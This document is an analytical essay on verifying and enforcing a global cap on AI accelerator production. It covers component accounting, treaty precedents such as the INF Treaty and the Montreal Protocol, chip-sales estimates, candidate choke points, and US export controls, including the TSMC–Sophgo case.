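Suppose a packager of Blackwell GPUs starts the year with 2.5 million memory stacks and receives 18 million more. It reports making 2 million good GPUs, which use 16 million stacks, and a 2 percent failure rate, which accounts for about 0.33 million more. It should then have 4.17 million stacks left in warehouses and on the line. If inspectors find only 4 million, the missing 170,000 would be enough for about 21,000 GPUs. Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of calculation to look for missing uranium and plutonium.

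The audit has to include unfinished work. Epoch AI assumes that packaging begins about eight weeks before a chip's sale, so a company selling 2 million Blackwell GPUs a year would have about 2.5 million memory stacks in GPUs it had not yet sold. An inspector who compared only a quarter's deliveries with the same quarter's sales could mistake that normal delay for cheating. The memory makers' delivery records are valuable because they come from different companies, often in a different country, so a packager who wanted to hide GPUs would need a memory maker to falsify its records too.

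### Inspectors at missile factory gates

Governments have placed foreign inspectors outside sensitive factories before, under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Harack and colleagues cite the treaty as an agreement that became possible once states had better ways to verify missiles.

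The INF Treaty was hard to verify at the Soviet plant at Votkinsk. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had first stages that looked similar from the outside. The treaty let American inspectors monitor the plant's exits around the clock for up to 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

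Inspectors at the gates could measure and weigh departing vehicles, and could further check any that were large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. At Votkinsk they could also X-ray missiles inside their canisters. Up to eight times a year, they could look inside an opened canister. They could not enter the assembly buildings, take a missile apart, or look inside vehicles that were too small or too light to hold a banned missile.

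That size rule kept the inspections practical and protected secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it would not work for chips. An SS-20 was about 16 meters long, while a person can carry an accelerator in one hand, so every vehicle and many bags would be large enough to hold one. A plant making 2 million accelerators a year would ship about 5,500 a day, in cartons that could equally hold server processors.

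Inspectors would have to open cartons or scan them. If 1 percent of the cartons labeled as server processors really held accelerators, inspectors who opened eight at random would have about an 8 percent chance of finding at least one. They would need to open about 300 for a 95 percent chance:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Opening 300 cartons is not much work for a plant that ships thousands, but it would expose more of the maker's other business than opening eight missile canisters did. The inspectors would also not see chips that left by another route, so they would still need to compare shipments with test records and HBM deliveries.

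Missiles were also easier to monitor because the INF Treaty allowed no SS-20s, so a single one leaving the plant would have proved a violation. A cap on accelerators allows most of them, so inspectors would need a reliable total. The 1991 START treaty is a closer comparison, since it kept American inspectors at Votkinsk to confirm how many mobile long-range missiles the plant produced. But they were counting a small number of very large objects from one factory.

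### How well outsiders count now

Anyone without access to the factories has to infer output from company accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's reported revenue among its chip models, divides each model's share by its estimated price, and checks the result against Nvidia's disclosed shipment figures. Its estimate for Google's TPUs starts from Broadcom's revenue. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon.

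Uncertainty about prices makes this count imprecise, as uncertainty about yields does at the fab. If a company earned $60 billion from a chip that cost between $30,000 and $40,000, it sold between 1.5 and 2 million of them. Epoch AI's calculations have further unknowns, such as the mix of models, and most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. An estimate with that uncertainty might run from 1.4 to 2.8 million, a wider range than an exact wafer count gave when yield was known only to be between 60 and 80 percent.

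Koopmanschap and Barten describe Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million, including 15.7 million with a known owner, as numbers of chips, but the figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips and the number of H100-equivalents differ widely for recent chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom had shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with the computing power of 2 million H100s.

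The total also depends on the stage at which one counts. By Epoch AI's estimate, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running in data centers at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Counting at the factory would give more than 20 million, because Epoch AI's sales total leaves out chips that vendors had made but not sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia alone held around 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. The 20 million figure is also out of date, because the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

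Epoch AI has heavily revised some of its chip sales estimates as it obtained better information. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that in March it cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, when it replaced inferences from one data center project with Amazon's own disclosures. In January it had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36 percent, although the number of chips rose by only 5 percent. It had underestimated how quickly Google switched to faster generations. An inspector at final test would not have to estimate the mix of generations, because the test identifies each chip's model.

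Other analysts' figures are often close to Epoch AI's, especially for Nvidia. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. Their 2025 estimates for Google differ more, with JP Morgan at 96,000 and Epoch AI at 81,000, possibly because JP Morgan included other Broadcom customers. This agreement is weaker evidence than an inspection, because analysts use many of the same company disclosures and could share the same errors.

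The ownership figures are also less direct than "traced" suggests, because nobody followed the 15.7 million H100-equivalents from factory to data center. According to the *Methodology* for its ownership data, Epoch AI divides sales among the large cloud companies using analysts' estimates, capital spending and Nvidia's remarks about its customers. Nvidia said, for example, that its five largest cloud customers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. This method can show that Microsoft owns a great deal of computing power, but not that a particular shipment reached Microsoft.

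About 78 percent of the total has a named owner under this method. Epoch AI at first left smuggled chips out of its estimate for Chinese buyers, but on April 30 it added an estimate of Nvidia chips smuggled to mainland China, according to its *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data.

Even inspectors at every test plant would miss this existing stock, because they could count only chips made after they arrived. Governments would have to declare older chips when they joined an agreement, and other parties would need some way to judge whether the declarations were complete. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, leaving around a million unaccounted for, and they treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is uncertain, since Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents from its ownership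 total in April 2026 after finding that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice.

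## Where could a limit on total output take hold?

Inspectors at final test could count the accelerators made worldwide each month, but someone still has to stop production when output reaches the limit. A government can do that effectively only at a stage that meets four conditions. Every accelerator must need what the stage supplies, or designers will do without it. Few other products should need it, or the limit will also restrict phones and PCs. Buyers should not be able to stockpile it beforehand or find a replacement within months. Some government must also have the legal power to halt production at that stage.

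Final test is a good place to count accelerators, but a maker that had used up its allowance could evade a cap there by testing its remaining finished accelerators elsewhere. Logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging are better candidates for a cap, though each has a weakness. HBM and packaging go mostly into accelerators, but firms can add packaging lines within a year or two, and buyers can stockpile memory. Advanced logic wafers are much harder to replace, but until recently nearly all of them went into other products.

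### How much of each component accelerators use

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and more than 90 percent of its HBM by value. They took only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers, meaning those made on 3- to 5-nanometer processes.

Epoch AI calculates these shares because the companies do not publish them. It starts from its estimates of chip sales, adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, and works out how much of each component every model uses. For example, one million Blackwell GPUs contain two million dies. If a wafer holds 60 dies, 75 percent of them work and 97 percent of packages survive assembly, those GPUs need

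2,000,000 ÷ (60 × 0.75 × 0.97) ≈ 46,000 wafers

That is about 1.4 percent of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers that Epoch AI estimates fabs supplied for the year's chips. Epoch divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up the result because TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced capacity. For HBM it uses Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market in 2025, and for CoWoS it interpolates between analysts' figures for capacity at the end of each year. It also allows for the delay between making a component and selling the finished chip, which is about 16 weeks for logic dies.

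Epoch AI's separate component model puts the shares lower, at 87 percent of CoWoS and 10 percent of logic. The two models imply similar numbers of wafers and differ mainly in their estimates of total supply. Epoch AI notes that neither model tracks smaller designers such as Meta and Microsoft. Accelerators therefore probably use more of the packaging than the four companies' share suggests.

The shares can also change quickly. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, the four designers' share of CoWoS capacity fell from 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 83 percent in the second, after TSMC added capacity. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

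Epoch AI's component data end in December 2025, before most accelerator families moved to 3 nanometers. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output that year and 86 percent in 2027. Those figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12 percent, because they cover only one process and include the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI servers.

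According to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*, the 3-nanometer process brought in 33 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and the 5-nanometer process 28 percent. At Epoch AI's median prices of $20,000 and $17,500 a wafer, TSMC shipped roughly equal numbers of 3-nanometer and 5-nanometer wafers. If AI took 60 percent of the 3-nanometer wafers, it took about 30 percent of the combined total, and the Blackwell dies that TSMC makes on its 5-nanometer family would add to that. AI's share of advanced logic has therefore probably more than doubled since 2025, although the broader definition accounts for some of the increase.

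TSMC's sales categories do not give a better figure. High-performance computing made up 68 percent of its revenue that quarter, but Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* notes that the category is broader than AI.

### Who loses under a cap on wafers?

Suppose that fabs make 100 units of advanced wafers, 12 for AI chips and 88 for everything else, as in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and governments want to halve the production of AI chips to 6 units. If they cut every customer by the same proportion, they also remove 44 units of phone processors, PC chips and other products, which is more than seven units for each unit of AI chips they prevent.

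The result is worse if the fabs sell the remaining wafers to the highest bidders and AI companies outbid everyone else. The governments would then have to cut all 88 non-AI units before AI lost any, and 94 units in total to halve AI production.

A cap on packaging would affect other products much less. The table compares the two, assuming that AI chips use 90 of every 100 units of packaging.

| Cap that halves AI chip production | Total still allowed | AI units lost | Other units lost |
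|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, equal cuts | 50 | 6 | 44 |
| Wafers, AI buyers outbid others | 6 | 6 | 88 |
| Packaging, equal cuts | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Packaging, AI buyers outbid others | 45 | 45 | 10 |

AI companies would probably outbid other buyers for wafers. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies made up only about 13 percent of an accelerator's component cost at the end of 2025, so doubling the price of wafers would raise that cost by about 13 percent. A phone processor carries no HBM, so the same increase would raise its cost by a far larger percentage.

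Competition for wafers in 2026 followed the same pattern without any cap. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported that TSMC had expanded its 3-nanometer capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month, still could not meet demand, and planned to raise prices by up to 15 percent. Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*, found that phone-chip designers were moving their best products to 2 nanometers, largely to avoid the crowded 3-nanometer lines. According to Xataka's *Apple encuentra en los 2 nm una salida a sus problemas*, a lack of advanced capacity at TSMC limited Apple's supply of processors during a recent quarter.

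The move to 3 nanometers means a wafer cap would remove fewer other chips for each AI chip. With AI at 60 percent of that process, equal cuts would remove two units of other chips for every three of AI chips. At the 86 percent share forecast for 2027, they would remove about one for every six. But AI companies could still take wafers from phones first. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phones would use 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2026, and that a quarter of those would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs if memory and packaging were available. A limit on 3 nanometers alone would also push designers to 2 nanometers, where Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) says TSMC plans to more than double its capacity in 2027. The limit would have to cover both processes and probably 5 nanometers.

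One strong advantage of capping logic wafers is that new capacity takes years to build. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC has run out of cleanroom space and must build more before it can install machines, so they do not expect it to fully meet demand for two years. Its next two 3-nanometer fabs in Tainan, Taiwan, should start mass production in the first halves of 2027 and 2028. A limit on the lithography machines that print the wafers would work even more slowly and would affect the same mixture of products as a wafer cap.

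### Ways around a cap on packaging

A limit on packaging would reduce AI chip sales within about two months. Buyers can store dies and memory, but nobody can stockpile time on a packaging line, and the parts are of little use until someone packages them. Inspectors would still have to watch the stored parts, because if fabs kept making dies at the old rate, the chip maker could package the surplus quickly at another plant or as soon as the limit ended.

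Taiwan's government could limit most of the world's supply of AI chips at the packaging stage. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*, which relays Taiwanese press reports, says that all of TSMC's packaging capacity is in Taiwan and that the company flies wafers there from its Arizona fab for packaging. But TSMC plans to add packaging in Arizona, and Taiwan's government would have no authority over that plant.

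Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity vary considerably. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's range for 2026, while Tom's Hardware cites a lower industry estimate. For 2027, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) relays market talk. The figures in the table are wafers per month.

| Source | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
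|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 90,000 to 110,000 at year-end | | |
| Tom's Hardware | Over 106,000 | 227,000 | |
| TrendForce | 120,000 to 140,000 | | |
| TecnoAndroid | 130,000 at year-end | | 260,000 at year-end |
| Chen | | At least 200,000 | |

The two estimates for 2026, 106,000 and 140,000 wafers a month, differ by about 4 million accelerators a year if each wafer is enough for about ten. That ratio follows from a forecast for 2027 by the research firm DIGITIMES, reported in UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, that the world will ship 26 million high-end accelerators, that TSMC will package 85.8 percent of them, and that its customers will need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers. With a gap that large, the parties to a cap could not set or check it from published capacity figures.

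DIGITIMES expects other companies to package the remaining 14.2 percent of accelerators, or 3.7 million, in 2027, even without a cap driving customers away from TSMC. It forecasts that by the end of that year ASE will be able to process 45,000 wafers a month with similar methods and Amkor 20,000. TecnoAndroid reports analysts' estimates that EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's rival process, will add the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028.

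Suppose Taiwan limited TSMC alone to packaging 100,000 wafers a month in 2027, when DIGITIMES expects its customers to want 180,000. ASE, Amkor and Intel could make up the shortfall of 80,000, since together they could have capacity for 80,000 to 85,000. Much of that capacity already has customers, since AMD and Nvidia plan to have ASE and Amkor package some of their new server processors, but accelerator companies could outbid them. Taiwan could extend the limit to ASE's plants on the island. To cover Amkor and Intel, it would need the cooperation of the United States and any other country where they have packaging plants.

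Moving a design to another packager takes time. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use EMIB for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027 and Google to use it for its TPU v9 a year later. But Chiam and colleagues describe a quicker switch, in which Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s for China after news that the United States would license their export.

Firms can also build packaging lines faster than fabs. Chen reports waits of at least seven to nine months for the equipment. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. A cap would raise the price of packaging and give companies in countries outside the agreement a reason to expand as TSMC did.

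A limit on CoWoS wafers would not apply to Intel's process, which uses small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of an interposer. TSMC is also developing a successor to CoWoS, called CoPoS, which replaces round wafers with rectangular panels. TrendForce reports that pilot production should start in mid-2027 and mass production in 2028 or 2029. The parties could avoid these gaps by wording the limit to cover every package that joins a processor to HBM, whatever the process. That definition would also exempt server processors such as AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, which need advanced packaging but use ordinary memory.

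### Ways around a cap on memory

Buyers can stockpile HBM, which is its main weakness as a place for a cap. Samsung reportedly sent 7 million stacks to Chinese companies just before the US export controls of December 2024. They were worth about $1.4 billion, according to Epoch AI, or nearly a fifth of the world market for that quarter. Negotiations over a cap would give every buyer in the world time to stockpile, probably much more than the Chinese companies had.

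Normal stocks are much smaller. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, of which about $1.4 billion was HBM for its GPUs under Epoch AI's median assumptions. That much HBM would last about three weeks at the rate Nvidia used it in 2025. Governments could reduce the problem by counting all stocks on the day an agreement began and deducting them from the first years' allowance, though they would first have to find the stocks.

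A limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would also have to apply to finished stacks, not to the DRAM wafers that go into them. Forecasts by Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of the bits that DRAM makers sell in 2026. Since HBM needs about three times the wafer area per bit, it takes a little over a fifth of DRAM wafers. A cap on DRAM wafers would therefore fall mainly on phones, PCs and ordinary servers, as a cap on logic wafers would have done in 2025.

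Even a perfect limit on HBM would not cover accelerators that use other memory. Cerebras, an American chip company, makes a processor from an entire wafer and puts 44 gigabytes of memory on the same silicon. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a processor for reading long prompts that uses GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards. These designs are less suited to some tasks, because GDDR7 is slower than HBM and large models do not fit in 44 gigabytes, so operators must spread them over several Cerebras machines. A tight cap on HBM would give designers a strong reason to accept these drawbacks, and a definition based on HBM would not cover the resulting chips. The parties would need a second test that covered any processor above some speed, whatever its memory.

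### In what unit should the parties set the limit?

A limit on the number of chips allows more computing power as each chip gets faster, and limits on components have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The table starts from a limit that would allow one million H100s and shows what happens if the industry switches to Blackwell. It uses the B300, which has eight HBM stacks and 288 gigabytes of memory, and treats each of its dies as equal in size to the H100's single die.

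| Unit of the limit | Amount that allows 1 million H100s | B300s allowed | H100-equivalents allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 million | 1 million | 2.5 million |
| HBM stacks | 5 million | 625,000 | 1.56 million |
| Logic dies | 1 million | 500,000 | 1.25 million |
| TPP | 15.84 billion | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Gigabytes of HBM | 80 million | 278,000 | 0.69 million |

A limit on chips would also encourage makers to build larger packages, and they could dispute what counts as one chip. Nvidia first called its Rubin rack the NVL144, counting dies, and later the NVL72, counting packages, although the rack held the same number of GPUs. Counting dies settles that dispute, but each new manufacturing process still fits more computing power into the same area.

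TPP avoids both problems because it measures speed directly. The parties would add up the number of each model that the plants made, multiplied by its rating:

total TPP = (units of model A × TPP of A) + (units of model B × TPP of B) + ...

If plants made 1 million H100s and 500,000 Blackwells, the total would be 15.84 billion plus 19.8 billion, or 35.64 billion.

Every design would then need a rating that all the parties accepted. Exporters already calculate TPP for chips that fall under US rules, but a company that keeps a chip for its own data centers may have no reason to publish the chip's specifications. Inspectors would need the design documents or permission to test the chip. A maker could also switch off some of a chip's computing units before the rating and turn them on again later through software. The parties could prevent this by rating all the units on the die, but defective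 units would then count against the maker's allowance.

A TPP limit does not count memory, so chipmakers would have a reason to add as much HBM as possible to each chip. A fixed limit would also allow fewer chips every year as designs improved. If a typical accelerator's speed doubled in two years, the number of chips allowed would halve. Chipmakers might accept that if they could charge twice as much for each one, but packaging firms and memory makers would lose business.

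### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent for a worldwide cap on production. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers, because both destroy the ozone layer. The original treaty froze CFCs at 1986 levels and then required cuts to half that amount. Later amendments ended nearly all production, by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

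The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol also had to choose a unit. Some of the chemicals do more damage than others, so they weighted each one by its ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so a country that made 100 tonnes of each had a total of 180. Companies could switch between CFCs as long as the weighted total stayed within the limit. Total processing performance (TPP) ratings would work the same way for accelerators, but they would need far more upkeep, because designers release new models every year, whereas the original treaty covered only eight substances, whose chemistry does not change.

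The treaty limited each country's consumption as well as its production, using this definition:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Consumption was defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 40 had a consumption of 70. Nobody had to measure what millions of users did with the chemicals. Under the same definition, Taiwan would have high production and low consumption of accelerators, and the United States the reverse. An agreement that limited only production would give the United States few duties, even though its companies buy most of the chips. A consumption limit would require US customs to record imports, and other parties could compare those records with Taiwan's exports.

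Limits on CFCs were easier to enforce because few companies made them. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. The US government gave production and import allowances to a small group of companies and did not have to license every refrigerator maker. The Montreal Protocol also put pressure on countries that had not joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them in 1990, and from 1993 a member's exports to them counted toward its own consumption.

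DuPont and its competitors could sell replacement chemicals, which made the limits easier for them to accept. Chipmakers have no comparable replacement to sell, because a cap on accelerators would be meant to reduce the supply of computing power itself.

CFC smuggling increased when developed countries ended production. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and factories in developing countries could legally make it for years afterward. Smugglers labeled new CFCs as recycled material, which the limits did not cover, or declared them as cargo in transit to another country. Estimates for the mid-1990s put the illegal trade at around 20,000 tonnes a year. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to require licenses for imports and exports.

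The Montreal Protocol worked despite CFC smuggling, partly because the illegal trade was only about 2 percent of the roughly one million tonnes the world made each year before the limits. A tonne of CFCs also does the same damage whoever releases it, so a small leak does little harm. Accelerators are different because one buyer can combine them. Two percent of the 26 million that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027 would be 520,000, enough for several leading AI systems.

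The Montreal Protocol relies on countries' own annual reports and has no routine factory inspections, but scientists can check the reports by measuring gases in the air. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and their colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after 2018. Hidden accelerator production would leave no comparable trace in the air.

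## Which stages can withhold supply from particular buyers?

Officials can deny accelerators to a buyer at a stage where the buyer has no seller outside the officials' reach, the law lets officials refuse the sale, and they can find out who will really use the goods. They do not need to know how much the sellers produce in total.

Having few sellers helps, but only if their governments cooperate. If one country refuses to supply a buyer and another country's companies sell to it, the first country loses revenue and achieves little.

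The real buyer is easiest to identify when the product is a large machine. ASML sells a few dozen EUV scanners a year, sends its own engineers to install them and services them for years, so it would soon notice if one moved. Accelerators are harder to trace because millions leave the factories each year, and many change hands several times before anyone turns them on.

| Stage | Main rules | Governments with the power | Status in December 2026 |
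|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Dutch export licenses, US equipment rules | Netherlands, United States | In force, and no scanner has gone to China |
| Other chipmaking equipment | US rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024, Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 | United States, Netherlands, Japan | In force, with yearly licenses for some foreign-owned fabs in China |
| HBM | US rule of December 2024 | United States, including over Korean makers | In force |
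| Foundry services | US foreign direct product rules, due diligence rule of January 2025 | United States, including over TSMC | In force, and stricter since November 19, 2026 |
| Finished accelerators | US chip rules since October 2022 | United States, with Taiwan planning its own controls | In force and wider since November 19, 2026, with some licensed sales to China |

### How US rules reach goods made abroad

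Nearly all accelerators are made outside the United States, yet most of these rules are American. US export rules apply to American-made goods wherever they go. They also cover a foreign product if controlled American parts and technology make up more than a set share of its value. This share, called the de minimis level, is usually 25 percent but is zero for some advanced goods. The foreign direct product rule covers even goods with no American parts, if the maker used American technology, software or equipment to produce them.

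Suppose a company orders accelerator dies from TSMC. The fab in Taiwan uses American machines, so the dies are direct products of American technology. If they are fast enough and the company is headquartered in China, TSMC needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to supply them, even if they never enter the United States. TSMC has good reason to comply, because BIS could fine it or cut it off from American equipment.

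According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS extended the rule in 2020 to any firm that used American technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Since December 2024 the rule has also covered foreign chipmaking tools bound for China if they contain any American chip, including chips that foreign fabs made with American machines. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, concludes in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* that this definition covers effectively every chip in the world. BIS exempted tools from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

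Allied governments have narrower powers. Their export laws grew out of agreements on weapons technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers most electronics, adds an item to its list only if every member, including Russia, agrees. CSIS found that an addition can take up to three years, and the arrangement's founding document rules out controls aimed at one country. Governments can also act alone. In June 2023, the Netherlands used an EU provision on public security to require export licenses for more chipmaking tools, and Japan did the same for 23 types of tools under a trade law from 1949.

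No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so Dutch and Japanese controls cover only goods leaving Dutch or Japanese territory. EU countries lack a counterpart to the US Entity List, which names companies that others may supply only with a license. Japan has such a list, but it covers only buyers connected with weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. CSIS thinks weak laws explain only part of the gap with the United States, since allies could often do more under existing laws. They also need enforcement staff and the will to act.

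### Scanners and other chipmaking equipment

EUV scanners meet the three conditions better than any other product in the chain. ASML has no rival, the Dutch government must license each export, and it is very hard to hide who bought a machine the size of a bus. The government licensed a sale to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the license lapse the next year, and no EUV scanner has ever gone to China. Asia Times attributes the Dutch ban to US diplomatic pressure. The United States can also restrict exports itself because the scanners contain American technology. It does not allow them even in fabs that TSMC or Samsung own in China, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews. The ban does not affect the older scanners that SMIC already has.

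Other tools have more makers and more permitted uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (October 2023) revised the bureau's controls from a year earlier. Some machines need a license because they are on a control list, while others need one only if the supplier knows they will help make advanced chips in China. For logic, "advanced" originally meant 16 nanometers or below. The supplier therefore has to know which production line a machine will serve. A Chinese fab could buy a deposition tool to make chips for washing machines and later move it to an advanced line.

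The Congressional Research Service describes several gaps in US export controls. In September 2025 the memory maker CXMT was not on the Entity List and could still buy American tools. That month, US authorities added other companies to the list and accused some of them of supplying controlled tools to SMIC.

Sellers that know who the buyer is can also test the limits of the law. After BIS told Applied Materials in 2020 that it needed a license to supply SMIC, the company moved final assembly and testing of some machines to its South Korean subsidiary, reasoning that they would then count as foreign products. BIS disagreed because production began in the United States and nearly all the parts came from there. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* reports that the company settled in February 2026 for about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allowed.

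Until December 2025, foreign-owned fabs in China had standing permission to import American tools. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix now need a new license each year for their Chinese plants, so BIS can regularly reconsider their access without closing the plants.

### High-bandwidth memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brought HBM under control in December 2024. The rule defines the product by how much data it moves for its size:

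memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimeters

The control applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. An HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes per second and has an area of roughly 120 square millimeters, so its density is nearly 7. The control covers every generation of HBM used in recent accelerators.

The foreign direct product rule binds SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron, so denying memory to a buyer depends on only three companies. They know their customers well because each supplier must qualify its memory with the designer of the accelerator. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the rules took effect on December 2, but companies had until December 31 to comply for certain items. This delay was a weakness because the stacks that Chinese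 companies stockpiled that month could supply Huawei for a long time.

The HBM control still seems to matter to Beijing. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that China pressed the United States to relax it and notes that some experts see HBM as a key constraint on Huawei's accelerators.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in September 2020 because of the US rules. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, later ordered dies from TSMC, which made and shipped them. In late 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a TSMC die inside. Evertiq, an electronics news site, reported that the die matched those Sophgo had ordered. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

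Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. In December 2025, the US House Select Committee on China put the number at nearly 3 million. TSMC's records should resolve the difference.

Even the lower figure of two million dies would supply about 800,000 H100-equivalents before packaging losses, since by published figures each die has about 40 percent of an H100's speed. Huawei's later flagship, the Ascend 910C, uses two of these dies. According to a letter from the Select Committee on China (2025), TechInsights found that the critical parts of the 910C came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. That finding dates from October 2025, about a year after TSMC cut off Sophgo, so Huawei was probably still using its stockpile.

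An inspector counting dies at TSMC would have found nothing wrong, because every die would have been recorded with Sophgo as the customer. TSMC knew how many dies it had made but not who they were really for, which became clear only when someone opened the finished product.

The United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist. The Dutch technology site Tweakers, citing Reuters, reported that TSMC might face a fine of $1 billion or more, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have announced one.

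### The foundry due diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with a rule for foundries and for the outside firms that package and test chips. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) directs them to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center accelerator unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise. Before that, a foundry could more easily accept a customer's description of its chip.

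Foundries can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if the designer counts as "authorized" because it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries and meets reporting conditions. They can also rely on the chip's size, which they estimate as follows:

approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimeter × die area

A finished package with fewer than 30 billion transistors is generally too small to be a leading accelerator. On a process with 90 million transistors per square millimeter, a 500-square-millimeter die would have about 45 billion, so it would still be presumed to be one. Customers can lie about what a chip is for, but the foundry knows the die's area because it makes the die. Because a customer could order several small dies and join them elsewhere, the limit applies to the whole package, and a trusted packager has to confirm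 the transistor count.

The foundry rule lost some of its force in May 2025, when the government abandoned the Diffusion rule, which had required licenses for accelerators worldwide. Since then, a foundry might presume that a chip is an accelerator and still need no license to ship it to a front company in an unrestricted country. A 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee, called this a foundry loophole and complained that guidance issued in May and June did not address it. Alexandra Alper of Reuters wrote in August that companies were unsure whether BIS would enforce the rule at all.

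BIS largely closed the gap in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that foundries now need a license, whatever the destination, to ship a presumed accelerator for a designer who is neither approved nor authorized. For designers in China and many other countries, BIS also removed two of the ways to overcome the presumption. The change also affects honest companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

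### Finished accelerators

American companies design nearly all the accelerators that other countries want to buy, so the United States has strong legal power over finished chips. Its controls date from October 2022, and since October 2023 they have used TPP together with a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The strictest tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and some slower chips with high density. Density matters because a buyer can combine many small, fast dies.

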